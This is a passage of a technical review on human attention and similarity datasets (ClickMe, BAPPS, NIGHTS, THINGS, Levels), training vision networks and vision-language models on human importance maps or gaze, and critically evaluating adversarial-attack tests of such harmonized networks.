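Linsley and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. The average player saw far fewer images than there were categories (1,000), so had little chance to learn category by category. Players didn't know how the game displayed their bubbles to the network. The 200 most active players did not improve with practice. The network recognised 53.64% of their images in the first half of their rounds and 53.61% in the second, and the difference between their first ten rounds (49.3%) and next ten (52.2%) was not significant. ClickMe also included the ten images that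 two groups of Clicktionary players had painted. Its maps of these images correlated with the Clicktionary maps at 0.59, about as well as the two Clicktionary groups' maps had correlated with each other.

The absence of any learning is fairly convincing evidence that people did not adapt to the network, since adapting should have made them win more often. The match with Clicktionary also suggests this but rests on ten images. Neither result rules out that the network could affect how far a map spreads, even if it had no effect on where people began. VGG16's output determined when a round ended, so a player whose first strokes were enough to end it left a small map, while a player whose sensible choices were not enough kept painting until time ran out.

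### Do people need the parts they paint?

A player might paint a part because it seems a good hint for someone else, rather than because human recognition depends on it. Linsley and colleagues checked this with 120 new participants, who had to decide as fast as possible whether a photograph showed an animal. Each trial showed a cross for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, then the image for 400 milliseconds. Participants had to press a key within 550 milliseconds of the image appearing. There were 40 animal images and 40 others. Visual noise hid most of each photograph, leaving visible only the most important region, which was moved to the centre. That region came from ClickMe maps for 60 participants and from Salicon for the other 60. Salicon is a set of 10,000 maps that record where people moved a computer mouse while they looked at photographs without any task.

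The ClickMe group reached its best performance with 6% of the image's pixels visible, while the Salicon group did not reach it until the whole image was visible.

This is good evidence that people can recognise objects quickly from the painted parts alone, and that these parts are much more useful for this than the parts that attract attention in idle viewing. However, the task was coarse. The images contained only eight kinds of object, including cats, zebras, couches and umbrellas, and a face is enough to identify something as an animal. ClickMe maps of animals nearly always centre on the face. No group saw randomly chosen parts of the object, so we can't tell whether the players' specific choices mattered or whether it was enough that they painted the object and not its surroundings. Fel and colleagues repeated the procedure with 199 people and the 200 Clicktionary images, this time to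 compare people with networks.

Eye tracking records where people look without relying on their opinion of what is important, but it is slow and expensive, so Salicon used the mouse as a substitute. Researchers also usually record gaze while people look at pictures passively, so a fixation may have nothing to do with recognising the object. In the Clicktionary data, the painted maps had a correlation of 0.03 with the fixations predicted by DeepGaze II, a model of human gaze, and 0.14 with Salicon's maps. Two networks trained on "human attention" may therefore have learned from almost unrelated data if one used gaze and the other used painted maps.

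### Judgments of small distortions: BAPPS

Researchers usually collect similarity judgments on triplets (sets of three images) because people find it easier to judge which images are more alike than to give consistent scores for how alike two images are.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) collected BAPPS, a dataset of 484,000 human judgments. In a typical trial, a person sees a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted copies, one perhaps blurred and the other slightly warped, and picks the copy closer to the original. This two-alternative forced choice took people about three seconds. The distortions include changes of colour and contrast, noise, blur, shifts, compression and the typical flaws of image-processing networks. Zhang and colleagues chose small patches because they rarely contain a whole object, so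 people have to judge by appearance rather than meaning.

People asked which of two distorted patches is closer to the original might still decide for themselves what "closer" means, so "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric" adds a test with a right answer. In this just-noticeable-difference test, a person sees one patch for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and a second patch for one second, then says whether the two were the same. Metrics that did well on this test also did well on the forced choices between patches (a correlation of 0.93 across methods), which suggests that those choices reflect something more stable than each person's own idea of "closer".

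To measure agreement, suppose a fraction p of the people prefer one copy. A person drawn at random will then agree with another on average with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If four out of five people prefer the left copy, consistency is 68%. Averaged over the six test sets, people were 73.9% consistent, where guessing would give 50%. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) still uses both BAPPS and ClickMe as benchmarks but gives the human ceiling of BAPPS as 83%. The higher figure probably covers only the artificial distortions, not the four test sets made from the output of real image-processing software, where the differences are harder to judge.

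### Judgments of whole scenes: NIGHTS

NIGHTS also uses a forced choice, but with complete pictures from an image generator instead of patches. Each trial shows a reference picture and two variations with roughly the same content. The variations differ in, for example, pose, layout, colour or the number of objects, and the person picks the one more like the reference. According to *LipSim* (2023), a paper on perceptual metrics with guaranteed robustness, the reference images derive from familiar collections, including ImageNet. *DiffSim* (2024), which uses NIGHTS as a benchmark, reports that the dataset contains 20,019 triplets.

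NIGHTS includes a triplet only if all of its 6 to 10 raters gave the same answer. This makes the labels very clean, but NIGHTS has no noise ceiling in the usual sense, because agreement is 100% by selection. Even if nine out of ten people in the population prefer one variation, six random raters are unanimous only 53% of the time. If seven out of ten prefer it, they are unanimous 12% of the time, so NIGHTS consists mostly of comparisons that almost nobody would dispute.

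### Judgments of meaning: THINGS and Levels

In each THINGS trial, a person sees photographs of three objects, such as an aeroplane, an elephant and a football, and picks the odd one out. Choosing the football implies that the aeroplane and the elephant are the most similar pair. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 4.7 million such answers from 12,340 people about 1,854 objects, each represented by a single photograph. The noise ceiling for predicting these answers is 66.67% accuracy, and guessing gives 33.3%. The answers cover less than half a percent of the roughly one billion possible triplets.

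Because the triplets in THINGS are random, they nearly always combine three unrelated objects. Muttenthaler and colleagues wanted to know whether models also match people on finer distinctions, so they collected a new dataset, Levels, with three kinds of triplet made from ImageNet photographs:

- Coarse triplets have three images from three different categories.
- Fine triplets have three images from the same category.
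- Class-boundary triplets have two images from one category and one from another.

Each trial in Levels starts with a cross shown for one second. Three photographs then appear, and the participant has between 1 and 15 seconds to choose the odd one out with an arrow key. Each person did this 330 times in a session of about 45 minutes. Another 16 trials, on which everyone in a pilot study had agreed, checked whether people were paying attention. Muttenthaler and colleagues kept 473 of the 508 recruits, removing those who failed these checks, responded too late too often, or did not finish.

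Five people saw each triplet. The noise ceiling is the average rate at which one person's answer matches the majority of the other four:

| Dataset | Answers per comparison | Guessing | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAPPS, forced choice | 2 in training set, 5 in test sets | 50% | 73.9% |
| NIGHTS | 6 to 10 | 50% | 100%, by selection |
| THINGS | usually 1 | 33.3% | 66.67% |
| Levels, coarse | 5 | 33.3% | 61.92% |
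| Levels, fine | 5 | 33.3% | 65.92% |
| Levels, class boundary | 5 | 33.3% | 89.21% |

People agree well when two of the images clearly belong together. They agree least on the coarse triplets, where the task doesn't specify whether to judge by colour, by use or by whether the thing is alive. The instructions for Levels explicitly allowed people to choose by meaning or by appearance.

### A ceiling that models can exceed

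A model can score above the noise ceiling, which measures how well people agree with each other. If the five answers to a Levels triplet split three, one and one, the three people in the majority each match the most common answer among the other four and the remaining two don't, so human agreement is 60%. A model that picks the majority answer scores 100%. In BAPPS, when people split four to one, a metric that picks the majority answer scores 80% and an average person scores 68%. Some of the models that Muttenthaler and colleagues trained score above the human figure on coarse triplets, which means that they predict the typical answer better than one person predicts another's.

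Scores on ClickMe also need careful interpretation. Papers usually divide a network's correlation with the human maps by the agreement between people. If that agreement is 0.66, a reported 50% is a raw correlation of 0.33. The average of all players' maps is also less noisy than the average of half of them, so a perfect model of the typical player could score above 100%.

### What the collection choices leave out

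**Ambiguous cases.** A classifier may well go wrong on images that people find hard to categorize, but most of these datasets contain little information about such images. NIGHTS discards them. ClickMe players read the category name before they started to paint, so their maps show what supports a known answer, not what made someone hesitate. Most THINGS triplets have only one answer, which isn't enough to distinguish a difficult choice from a careless one. Levels is the exception because it keeps the disputed triplets and records response times, which Muttenthaler and colleagues use as a sign of how unsure a person was.

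People's judgments of how similar images are depend on context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Next to a picture of a deer, people pick the canoe as the odd one out, while a model that ignores the deer groups the two vehicles and picks the dog. The paper's data come from *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings* (Roads and Love, 2020), in which participants saw one image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues turned these answers into triplets, with the central image as context. Models that used the context predicted the odd one out 8 to 9 percentage points more often than models that did not.

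Some of this gain comes from the conversion itself. The "odd" image in each triplet is one that the participant had judged less similar to the central image, so a model that can't see the central image lacks information the participant used. The example is still fair criticism of THINGS and Levels, which treat the similarity of two objects as one fixed number. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) addresses the problem more directly by asking people for the odd one out with respect to a named aspect, such as lighting, pose or background.

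**Differences between people.** These datasets all describe an average person, and that average comes from a narrow group of people. The Levels participants were 18 to 50 years old, fluent in English and registered with an online recruitment service. Zhang and colleagues recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and the Clicktionary players came from there and from introductory university courses. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that judgments may vary systematically between individuals and cultures, but their design can't measure by how much. Five different people answered each triplet once, so a split vote might reflect stable disagreement between people or answers that would change if the same people were asked again.

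The most serious gap for attack robustness is that none of these datasets includes adversarial perturbations. The ClickMe, THINGS and Levels participants judged ordinary photographs, and the pictures in NIGHTS differ in ways anyone can see. BAPPS comes closest to an attack. In its same-or-different test, people called 27.9% of the distorted patches identical to the original, so the dataset does contain changes that people overlook. But nobody optimised these changes to mislead a network, and that makes a large difference in an image with many pixels. A patch in BAPPS has 12,288 colour values. If the change is random noise, typically only about 0.9% of its length (1/√12,288) lies along any one direction, including the one in which a given network is most fragile, whereas an attacker can put the whole change in that direction.

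Researchers could run the same-or-different test on adversarial examples with few changes, showing the original and the perturbed image for a second each. From the answers, they could learn which perturbations people notice, and at what size.

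## Training on attention maps: accuracy and agreement with people

To train a network on human importance maps, researchers need a map from the network to compare them with. The Brown laboratory that made ClickMe first used the activity of an attention module, which strengthens or weakens the network's internal responses at each location, and later used the input gradient. Both methods add a term to the cross-entropy loss that grows as the network's map differs more from the human one.

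### Supervising an attention module

Linsley and colleagues built their module, called GALA (global-and-local attention), into ResNet-50. Partway through, this network represents an image as a grid of 14 by 14 locations, with many channels at each location that respond to different patterns. GALA rescales these responses in four steps:

1. A global branch averages each channel over the whole image and passes the averages through a small network, which returns one number per channel.
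2. A local branch combines all the channels at each location into one number per location.
3. The module mixes the two sets of numbers by addition and multiplication, in proportions it learns, and squeezes the results into the range from −1 to 1.
4. It multiplies the original responses by these results. A value near zero silences a response, and a negative value flips its sign.

The researchers placed the module at six layers and trained the network with the loss

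L = cross-entropy + λ Σ_l ‖ R_l/‖R_l‖_2 − A_l/‖A_l‖_2 ‖_2

Here R_l is the ClickMe map, shrunk to the grid of layer l, and A_l is the strength of the attention activity at each location. Each map is divided by its norm so that only the patterns are compared. Linsley and colleagues trained five networks at each of a range of λ values and chose λ = 6, which improved both accuracy and agreement with the maps.

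They trained on 329,036 pairs of an image and a map. Some images must appear several times, because ClickMe covered only 196,499 different ones.

| Network | Top-1 error | Agreement with ClickMe maps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 44% |
| ResNet-50, maps applied directly to its features | 61.3% | 31% |
| GALA, without maps | 53.9% | 64% |
| GALA, with maps | 49.3% | 89% |

Top-1 error is the share of test images for which the network's first choice is wrong. The last column gives agreement with people as a percentage of the correlation between two players, which was 0.58, so 89% means a raw correlation of about 0.51. Two players who painted different images would score 31% on this scale, and the network in the second row scored no higher.

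The module alone lowered the error by 9.8 percentage points, and the maps lowered it by another 4.6. When the researchers trained on all 1.28 million ImageNet images, with maps for about 15% of them, the maps lowered the error by only 1.1 points, from 27.3% to 26.2%. The gain may have been smaller because the network had already learned much of the same information from the extra images, or because most images had no map.

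The supervised attention carried over to new photographs. On 2,055 pictures from COCO, a dataset with hand-drawn object outlines, the overlap between attention and object (where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.26 with map training and 0.03 without it. However, attention is only an intermediate step, and ResNet-50 also passes an unmodified copy of its responses around each module, so information that the attention suppresses can still reach the final decision.

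### The neural harmonizer

The neural harmonizer of Fel and colleagues acts on the input gradient, which reflects every path through the network, and it needs no special module. For each training image that has a ClickMe map, the training program does the following:

1. It computes the input gradient, which serves as the network's saliency map.
2. It blurs and shrinks this map repeatedly, producing a "pyramid" of versions from fine to coarse, and does the same to the human map.
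3. It standardises every version by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.
4. It sets all negative values to zero, which leaves only the locations of above-average importance.
5. It measures the ℓ_2 distance between the two maps at each level of the pyramid and adds up the distances.
6. It adds the cross-entropy and a standard penalty on large parameters.

In symbols, with g for the saliency map, φ for the human map, P_i for level i of the pyramid, z for standardisation and ⁺ for setting negative values to zero:

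L = λ₁ Σ_i ‖ z(P_i(g))⁺ − z(P_i(φ))⁺ ‖_2 + cross-entropy + λ₂ Σ_j θ_j²

*Aligning human and machine vision*, the supplement to the paper by Fel, Felipe and colleagues, explains that ClickMe maps are not accurate to the pixel. The coarse levels reward a network for finding the right region even if the details differ, and steps 3 and 4 remove some of the noise.

In a four-pixel map with saliency values of 8, 2, 1 and 1, standardising the values and setting the negatives to zero leaves 1.71, 0, 0 and 0. A human map of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 becomes 1.51, 0.30, 0 and 0. The distance at this level is about 0.37, mostly because the second pixel has above-average importance in the human map but not in the network's. Multiplying all the saliency values by 100 would not change the distance, so the loss does not depend on the gradient's length.

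Fel and colleagues trained several common networks in this way on the full ImageNet training set, using only the classification loss for images without a ClickMe map. The largest change was in a vision transformer (ViT), a type of network that cuts the image into patches and repeatedly exchanges information between them. Its saliency maps' agreement with ClickMe rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the human ceiling, or from about 0.19 to 0.48 as a raw correlation. The average ClickMe map scored below 38%, the best score of any network without harmonization, so a learned preference for the centre of the image cannot explain the rise.

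The harmonized ViT was also about 4 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet. VGG16 and ResNet-50 improved similarly, while EfficientNetB0 agreed much better with people but was hardly more accurate. Other groups had trained the comparison networks, so part of an accuracy gain could come from a better training recipe. To check this, Fel and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and VGG16 with their recipe but without the maps, and both networks matched their published accuracy. They mention no such check for the ViT, so it is less certain that the maps caused its accuracy gain than its gain in agreement.

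### What the harmonized networks learned

The harmonized networks also agreed better with the Clicktionary maps, which cover different images and come from games between two people. ClickMe players were instead partnered with a network, so the harmonizer did more than fit peculiarities of ClickMe, such as any influence that network had on the maps.

The rapid animal-detection test measures decisions instead of maps. People and networks classified greyscale pictures of five kinds of animal and five kinds of vehicle, with between 1% and 100% of the pixels from the Clicktionary map visible against noise. The networks output one of their usual 1,000 categories, and any animal category counted as "animal". Fel and colleagues compared how quickly accuracy rose as more of the object appeared, relative to each observer's accuracy on intact pictures. The ordinary ViT used the visible parts less efficiently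 than people did. The harmonized ViT was much closer to people, although its training loss had no term for this task.

This is the best evidence that the harmonizer changed how the network makes decisions and not just its saliency maps. The evidence is not fully independent, because the test reveals the parts that people mark as important, and the harmonizer trains networks to be sensitive to such parts. Revealing equally large but less important parts of the same objects would show whether the harmonized ViT resembles people more generally. Across the networks without harmonization, agreement with Clicktionary maps barely predicted agreement with people on this test (a correlation of 0.21, not statistically significant), so relying on the same places as people is largely separate from using them in the same way.

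The harmonizer more than doubled the agreement between the ViT's gradient maps and the ClickMe maps. More puzzlingly, the supplement reports that it did not make the ViT's attention any more similar to the ClickMe maps. Each layer of a ViT computes attention weights, which determine how much information each patch takes from every other patch. Combining these weights across layers gives an "attention rollout", an estimate of how much each patch contributes to the output. The rollouts of the harmonized ViT had a correlation of 0.38 with the ClickMe maps, and those of the ordinary ViT had 0.393.

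Fel and colleagues conclude that the harmonizer changes how the ViT integrates visual information into a decision, but not how it allocates attention. That is plausible, because attention weights describe only how information moves between patches. The gradient also depends on what the network computes from that information, and the loss constrains only the gradient. The supplement's figures appear to be raw correlations. If so, the ordinary ViT's rollouts already matched people about twice as well as its gradients did. Whether a network "looks where people look" therefore depends heavily on which of its maps one measures.

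### Fake faces and unfamiliar data

ImageNet tests use the same kinds of photographs as the training set. In *CYBORG*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame (2021) took their test images from different sources than their training images, so their results are relevant to natural-shift robustness. They used human maps to train networks to distinguish photographs of real faces from computer-generated ones. To collect the maps, they showed 363 people pairs of one real and one generated face, and asked them to pick one and mark the regions that supported their choice. People were right 69.2% of the time, and the researchers kept only the markings from correct answers, which left 1,821 training images.

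Their loss uses a class activation map (CAM). In many networks, the score of a category is the average, over the locations in the last layer, of a weighted sum of the channels there. The CAM shows these sums before averaging, and so how much each location contributes to the score. It is cheaper to train on than the input gradient because it needs no derivatives with respect to the pixels. With both maps scaled to run from 0 to 1, the loss for one image is

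L = ½ ‖human map − CAM‖² − ½ log p_y

Boyd and colleagues tested the networks on 100,000 real faces and on 100,000 fakes from each of six generators. They say the training data included none of the six, but half of the fakes they showed to people came from StyleGAN2, one of the six. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random real face. Guessing gives 0.5. Each value is an average over ten training runs.

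| Generator | DenseNet, no maps | DenseNet, maps | DenseNet, no maps, 7 times the data | Xception, no maps | Xception, maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 0.580 | 0.702 | 0.601 | 0.740 | 0.725 |
| StyleGAN | 0.563 | 0.645 | 0.629 | 0.704 | 0.754 |
| StyleGAN2 | 0.529 | 0.704 | 0.716 | 0.826 | 0.873 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | 0.528 | 0.705 | 0.714 | 0.818 | 0.868 |
| StyleGAN3 | 0.489 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 0.701 | 0.771 |
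| StarGANv2 | 0.403 | 0.513 | 0.358 | 0.431 | 0.473 |

On most generators, DenseNet did at least as well with the maps as with seven times the training data. The extra data helped slightly more on StyleGAN2 and the closely related StyleGAN2-ADA, the generators most like those in training, probably because a network learns little about fakes from other sources by seeing more images from the same ones. Xception gained less from the maps, and neither network did clearly better than chance on StarGANv2.

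A follow-up, *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2024), added two tasks. One was spotting fake irises shown to an eye scanner, such as printouts or patterned contact lenses, and the other was finding abnormalities in chest X-rays, using eye-tracking data from radiologists. With the same loss setting for all tasks, human maps raised DenseNet's AUC from 0.528 to 0.619 on faces, from 0.881 to 0.911 on irises and from 0.734 to 0.756 on X-rays. Tuning the loss separately for each task and network raised these figures to 0.714, 0.929 and 0.762, but ordinary training received no comparable tuning. Ordinary training needed 2.4 times as many images to catch up on irises and 6.1 times as many on X-rays. On faces, the available data was not enough for it to catch up.

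The face result is sensitive to the details of training. In *Divisive Decisions*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) trained the same architecture, DenseNet, with the original loss and obtained an AUC of 0.602, compared with an average of 0.647 for the six DenseNet values with maps in the 2021 table. Their improved version of the loss compares the human map with the difference between the CAMs for "real" and "fake", because that difference decides the answer. It reached 0.651 on faces but lowered the AUC on X-rays from 0.866 to 0.857.

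Piland and colleagues also showed that a CAM can be a poor guide to what a network bases its decision on. They trained networks with false "human" maps that marked only the edges of the image, and most of the networks' CAMs moved to the edges. Earlier work had shown that CAMs can be manipulated in this way without loss of accuracy. This can happen because each location in the last layer summarises a large part of the image, so a location at the edge can carry information about the eyes. Good agreement between a CAM and a human map is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the features people marked. The gains on unfamiliar fakes are better evidence that training on human maps changed what the network learned.

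### Do the gains persist in vision-language models?

Vision-language models take images and text as input and produce text. They are usually trained on far more data than the networks above, so human maps might help them less. Most work on training them with human attention uses gaze recorded while people perform the task, instead of painted maps.

Salamatian, Abaskohi and colleagues (2025), in *ChartGaze*, tracked the eyes of 32 students who answered yes-or-no questions about charts. They then fine-tuned four models on the same questions, with and without a penalty on the difference between the model's attention and the gaze map. The penalty raised accuracy by 1.2, 1.5 and 2.6 percentage points in three general-purpose models. In the fourth, ChartGemma, which had already trained on more than 120,000 charts, the gain was 0.2 points and not significant. The correlation between the model's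 attention and human gaze rose in all four, from near zero to about 0.4.

To test whether the models used the regions they now attended to, Salamatian and colleagues masked the parts of each chart that people had looked at. The accuracy of the largest model, InternVL2-8B, fell from 67.9% to 59.9% with gaze training and from 65.4% to 60.1% without it. Gaze training no longer improved accuracy once those regions were masked, which suggests that the supervised attention affected the answers.

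Closer agreement with people did not always improve accuracy. When the researchers blurred the gaze maps more heavily, the correlation for their smallest model rose from 0.39 to 0.49, but its accuracy fell from 63.8% to 61.5%, below the 62.6% it reached without gaze. The gain from gaze also depended on the amount of training data. For InternVL2-8B, it was 3.9 points with a quarter of the training set and 2.6 points with all of it.

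Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, tested whether such gains persist after further training. They recorded people's fixations in 7,109 trials of reading charts, counting objects or searching crowded scenes. A larger model used the fixations to write out reasoning in which every step names a point in the image. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, which has about eight billion parameters, on this reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and did not use gaze. The comparison model went through the same stages but was trained on reasoning written without fixations.

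| Training | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, after reinforcement learning | Gaze agreement, fine-tuned | Gaze agreement, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without gaze | 64.2% | 68.8% | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Gaze as a guide | 65.3% | 68.8% | 0.84 | 1.15 |
| A step for every fixation | 55.9% | 65.3% | 1.04 | 1.03 |

Gaze agreement measures, in bits per fixation, how much better the model's points predict where people looked than a uniform guess does. Using one group of people's fixations to predict another's gives 1.97 bits.

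The 1.1-point gain in accuracy disappeared after reinforcement learning, but the gain in agreement with people remained. The gaze-guided model placed its points on or near the right object in 84.1% of steps, compared with 79.8% without gaze guidance. Imitating every fixation made the fine-tuned model much less accurate, no better than a model trained on fixations from unrelated images (55.8%). Sarch and colleagues attribute this to limits of human memory and eyesight that the model does not share. For example, people look back at things they have forgotten, and the model that imitated this often got stuck in loops.

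Other recent results are harder to compare. In *Gaze-VLM*, Pani and Yang (2025) trained a model to attend to where people wearing cameras were looking. Its descriptions of the current activity scored about 7% higher than without gaze, and its predictions of the next few seconds scored up to 11% higher. The scores measure similarity in meaning to descriptions that GPT-4V, another AI model, wrote. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) and *GazeAct* (2026) apply similar losses to models that control robots. In *Gaze Prompts* (2026), a robot trained with such a loss succeeded on 60% of attempts at one task. A version that was also shown a crosshair at the predicted gaze point succeeded on 72%, or 58% when the researchers removed the crosshair. The crosshair comparison used 50 attempts, so a gap of this size could be chance.

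Newer models also acquire some of this agreement without gaze data. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) compared two unmodified models with human fixations on 4,887 scenes. People viewed some scenes freely and searched others for an object. Both models matched people better when given the same instruction as the people, even in scenes that did not contain the object. In Sarch and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning for correct answers raised the comparison model's gaze agreement by 0.28 bits, about twice the 0.13 bits that human gaze data had added during fine-tuning.

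## Attack tests of models trained on attention maps

The neural harmonizer trains a network's input gradient to resemble a map of what people find important, and most attacks follow that gradient. An attack on a harmonized network should therefore look different from an attack on an ordinary one. *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 14 harmonized networks by measuring how large a perturbation had to be to change a network's answer and where in the image it fell.

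### Perturbation tolerance and adversarial alignment

Perturbation tolerance is the ℓ_2 size of the smallest perturbation an attack finds that changes the network's decision, averaged over images. Adversarial alignment is the rank correlation between a successful perturbation and the image's human importance map, also averaged over images.

Suppose an image has four pixels, to which people give importances of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and an attacker looks for the smallest change that fools each of three networks:

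| Network | Change to each pixel | ℓ_2 size | Rank correlation with the human map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 12, 0 | 13 | 0.2 |
| B | 12, 4, 3, 0 | 13 | 1 |
| C | 1.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0 | 1.3 | 1 |

Networks A and B are equally tolerant, but to fool B the attacker has to change mainly the pixel that matters most to people. Network C has the same alignment as B, but a change a tenth as large fools it. Linsley and colleagues argue that a robust network should score high on both tolerance and alignment, as B does.

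### The attack and its results

The researchers picked 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, one per category, all with ClickMe maps. For each image and network, they ran a binary search over the attacker's budget, starting with the range from 0.001 to 10:

1. Run three steps of ℓ_2 PGD with the budget in the middle of the range.
2. If the network now gets the image wrong, search the lower half of the range next. Otherwise, search the upper half.
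3. Repeat until the range is very narrow.
4. Record the ℓ_2 distance between the original image and the attacked one.

The 14 harmonized networks cover only six architectures. Six networks are versions of ConvNeXt Tiny and four are versions of MaxViT Tiny, trained with different weights on the map loss. For comparison, the researchers adversarially trained four ResNet-50s against ℓ_∞ perturbations of different sizes and attacked a large collection of published networks.

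A harmonized ResNet-50 tolerated perturbations of 14.69 on average, about 61% of the 23.95 that an adversarially trained one tolerated. The harmonized network was not trained on perturbed images. It was also 14% more accurate on ImageNet, avoiding the loss of accuracy that adversarial training usually causes.

It is unclear how much of the 14.69 is due to the human maps. The tolerance of a ResNet-50 without the harmonizer appears only in a chart, at the start of an arrow, and not in the paper's text or on the project page of the Serre Lab, the Brown laboratory behind the study. Linsley and colleagues also trained control networks without the full harmonizer loss for four of the architectures, but not for ResNet-50. A control matters because more accurate networks generally tolerated larger perturbations in this study, with or without human maps, so a better training recipe might raise tolerance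 by itself. The four MaxViT networks could have provided another check. Raising the weight on the maps from 1 to 10 increased the networks' agreement with people from 45.3% to 59.0% and lowered their accuracy by only half a percentage point. If the maps cause the tolerance, it should rise with agreement, but the paper's text doesn't give each network's tolerance.

The comparison with adversarial training probably also favors the harmonizer. The adversarially trained networks were trained on ℓ_∞ perturbations but tested on ℓ_2 ones. The published algorithm also counts an attack as successful whenever the network's output differs from the correct label. An image that the network already misclassifies therefore has a tolerance of almost zero, which lowers the average for a less accurate network. If the researchers kept such images, and if the 14% is a difference in percentage points, the averages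 over correctly classified images would be about 19 for the harmonized network and 38 for the adversarially trained one, a ratio of 2 instead of 1.6.

Both reported averages are also above 10, the stated upper limit of the search. Either the paper reports distances and budgets in different units, or the actual limit was higher. Readers can still compare the two networks, but they can't convert 14.69 into the budgets that other studies use.

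The harmonized networks had higher adversarial alignment than every other network in the study. Their average was well above the score of the most aligned network without harmonization, and the difference was far too large to be due to the choice of images. Adversarially trained networks had moderate alignment. In the paper's examples, attacks on harmonized networks distort a monkey's face and leave the rest of the picture alone, while attacks on the other networks change the background at least as much as the animal.

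The training objective makes this result less surprising. When ℓ_2 PGD starts from the original image, its first step is a rescaled copy of the input gradient of the loss, and the harmonizer trains a closely related gradient to resemble ClickMe maps. Measuring the overlap between the perturbation and ClickMe maps is therefore close to measuring the training objective again on new images. Some of the overlap may also arise because both are concentrated near the centre of the image, since even ClickMe maps of unrelated images correlate at 0.18. Comparing each perturbation with the map of a different image would have measured this effect.

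### Would people notice the attack?

Linsley and colleagues think alignment with human attention helps protect a network against attacks. A harmonized network recognises a monkey largely by its face, so an attacker has to alter the face to fool it. People rely on the face too, so they should either notice the change or find the monkey harder to recognise themselves, which would make the attack much less effective.

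The study did not test the last step of this argument. It measured overlap with importance maps, but no participant looked at an attacked image to say whether anything was wrong with it or what it showed. Overlap is a poor measure of whether people would notice an attack or what they would see in the image. Network C in the example above has perfect alignment, yet the change that fools it could be far too faint to see. People also tend to find noise harder to see on a detailed texture such as fur than on a plain background, so a perturbation of the face could be less visible than an equally large one in the sky.

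Noticing an attack is also different from being misled by it. People who notice the change can discard the image, but people who are misled in the same way as the network will give the same wrong answer. When a system sorts images automatically, a person may never see them.

Existing experiments offer a way to test this argument. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, asked people to categorise perturbed images and found that small perturbations generated by ordinary networks rarely changed their answers. Networks trained to be robust, however, can find perturbations that change the category people perceive. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that perturbations can bias people's choices towards the network's answer even when people still see the original object clearly. Researchers could run the same tests with perturbations of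 equal size from harmonized and ordinary networks. If the argument is right, people should notice the perturbations from harmonized networks more often, or make more errors on them.

### How strong was the attack?

Three steps are very few for PGD, so the attack may miss the smallest perturbation that fools the network and overestimate its tolerance. The binary search can make a single failure worse. Suppose a perturbation of size 2 would fool the network. The attack succeeds with a budget of 5, so the search tries 2.5, where the attack fails. The search then tests only budgets between 2.5 and 5, and returns a tolerance of at least 2.5.

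Linsley and colleagues justify using PGD by calling it the strongest attack that uses only gradients. Mądry and colleagues conjectured this from experiments with many restarts, and their conjecture does not extend to a single run of three steps. Even with ten steps, PGD can overestimate robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at an ℓ_∞ budget of 4/255 and measured 40.0% accuracy under ten-step PGD but 35.0% under AutoAttack.

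The comparison would still be valid if the error were the same for every network, but the error could be larger for harmonized networks. The harmonizer acts on the gradient at the training images and leaves the scores elsewhere largely unconstrained. A network could satisfy it with a small gradient concentrated on the face, while at nearby inputs its decision still depends strongly on background texture. This would be a form of gradient masking. PGD would follow the gradient, use its three steps on the face, and need a large perturbation to succeed, although a small change to the background would have been enough. This would produce the high tolerance and high alignment that the study reported.

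There is some evidence against this explanation. The attack eventually succeeded on every image and every network, so the gradients were not useless. The harmonized ViT also came closer to people in the rapid animal-detection test, which doesn't use gradients, so the maps seem to have changed its decisions. Ganz and colleagues showed that a loss on gradient direction can produce real robustness, though they used richer targets than ClickMe maps. This evidence doesn't show how much of the 14.69 would remain under a better attack.

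The paper's appendix describes two further checks:

- With an ℓ_∞ version of PGD, the researchers found a similar pattern. They report a correlation of 0.72, which the main text presents as the correlation between accuracy and tolerance, and the appendix as the one between ℓ_2 and ℓ_∞ tolerance.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a small perturbation directly, by minimising a weighted sum of its size and a term that penalises failure to change the decision. It takes many more steps than PGD. On 100 published networks and 100 images, its results had a rank correlation with those of PGD of 0.71 for tolerance and 0.87 for alignment.

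These checks support the comparison among ordinary networks but help much less with the harmonizer. The Carlini-Wagner sample was 50 convolutional networks and 50 vision transformers from the published collection. None had trained on human maps, so the sample would not have revealed masking caused by the harmonizer. The rank correlation also shows only that the two attacks order the networks similarly, which could be true even if PGD overestimated every tolerance by half.

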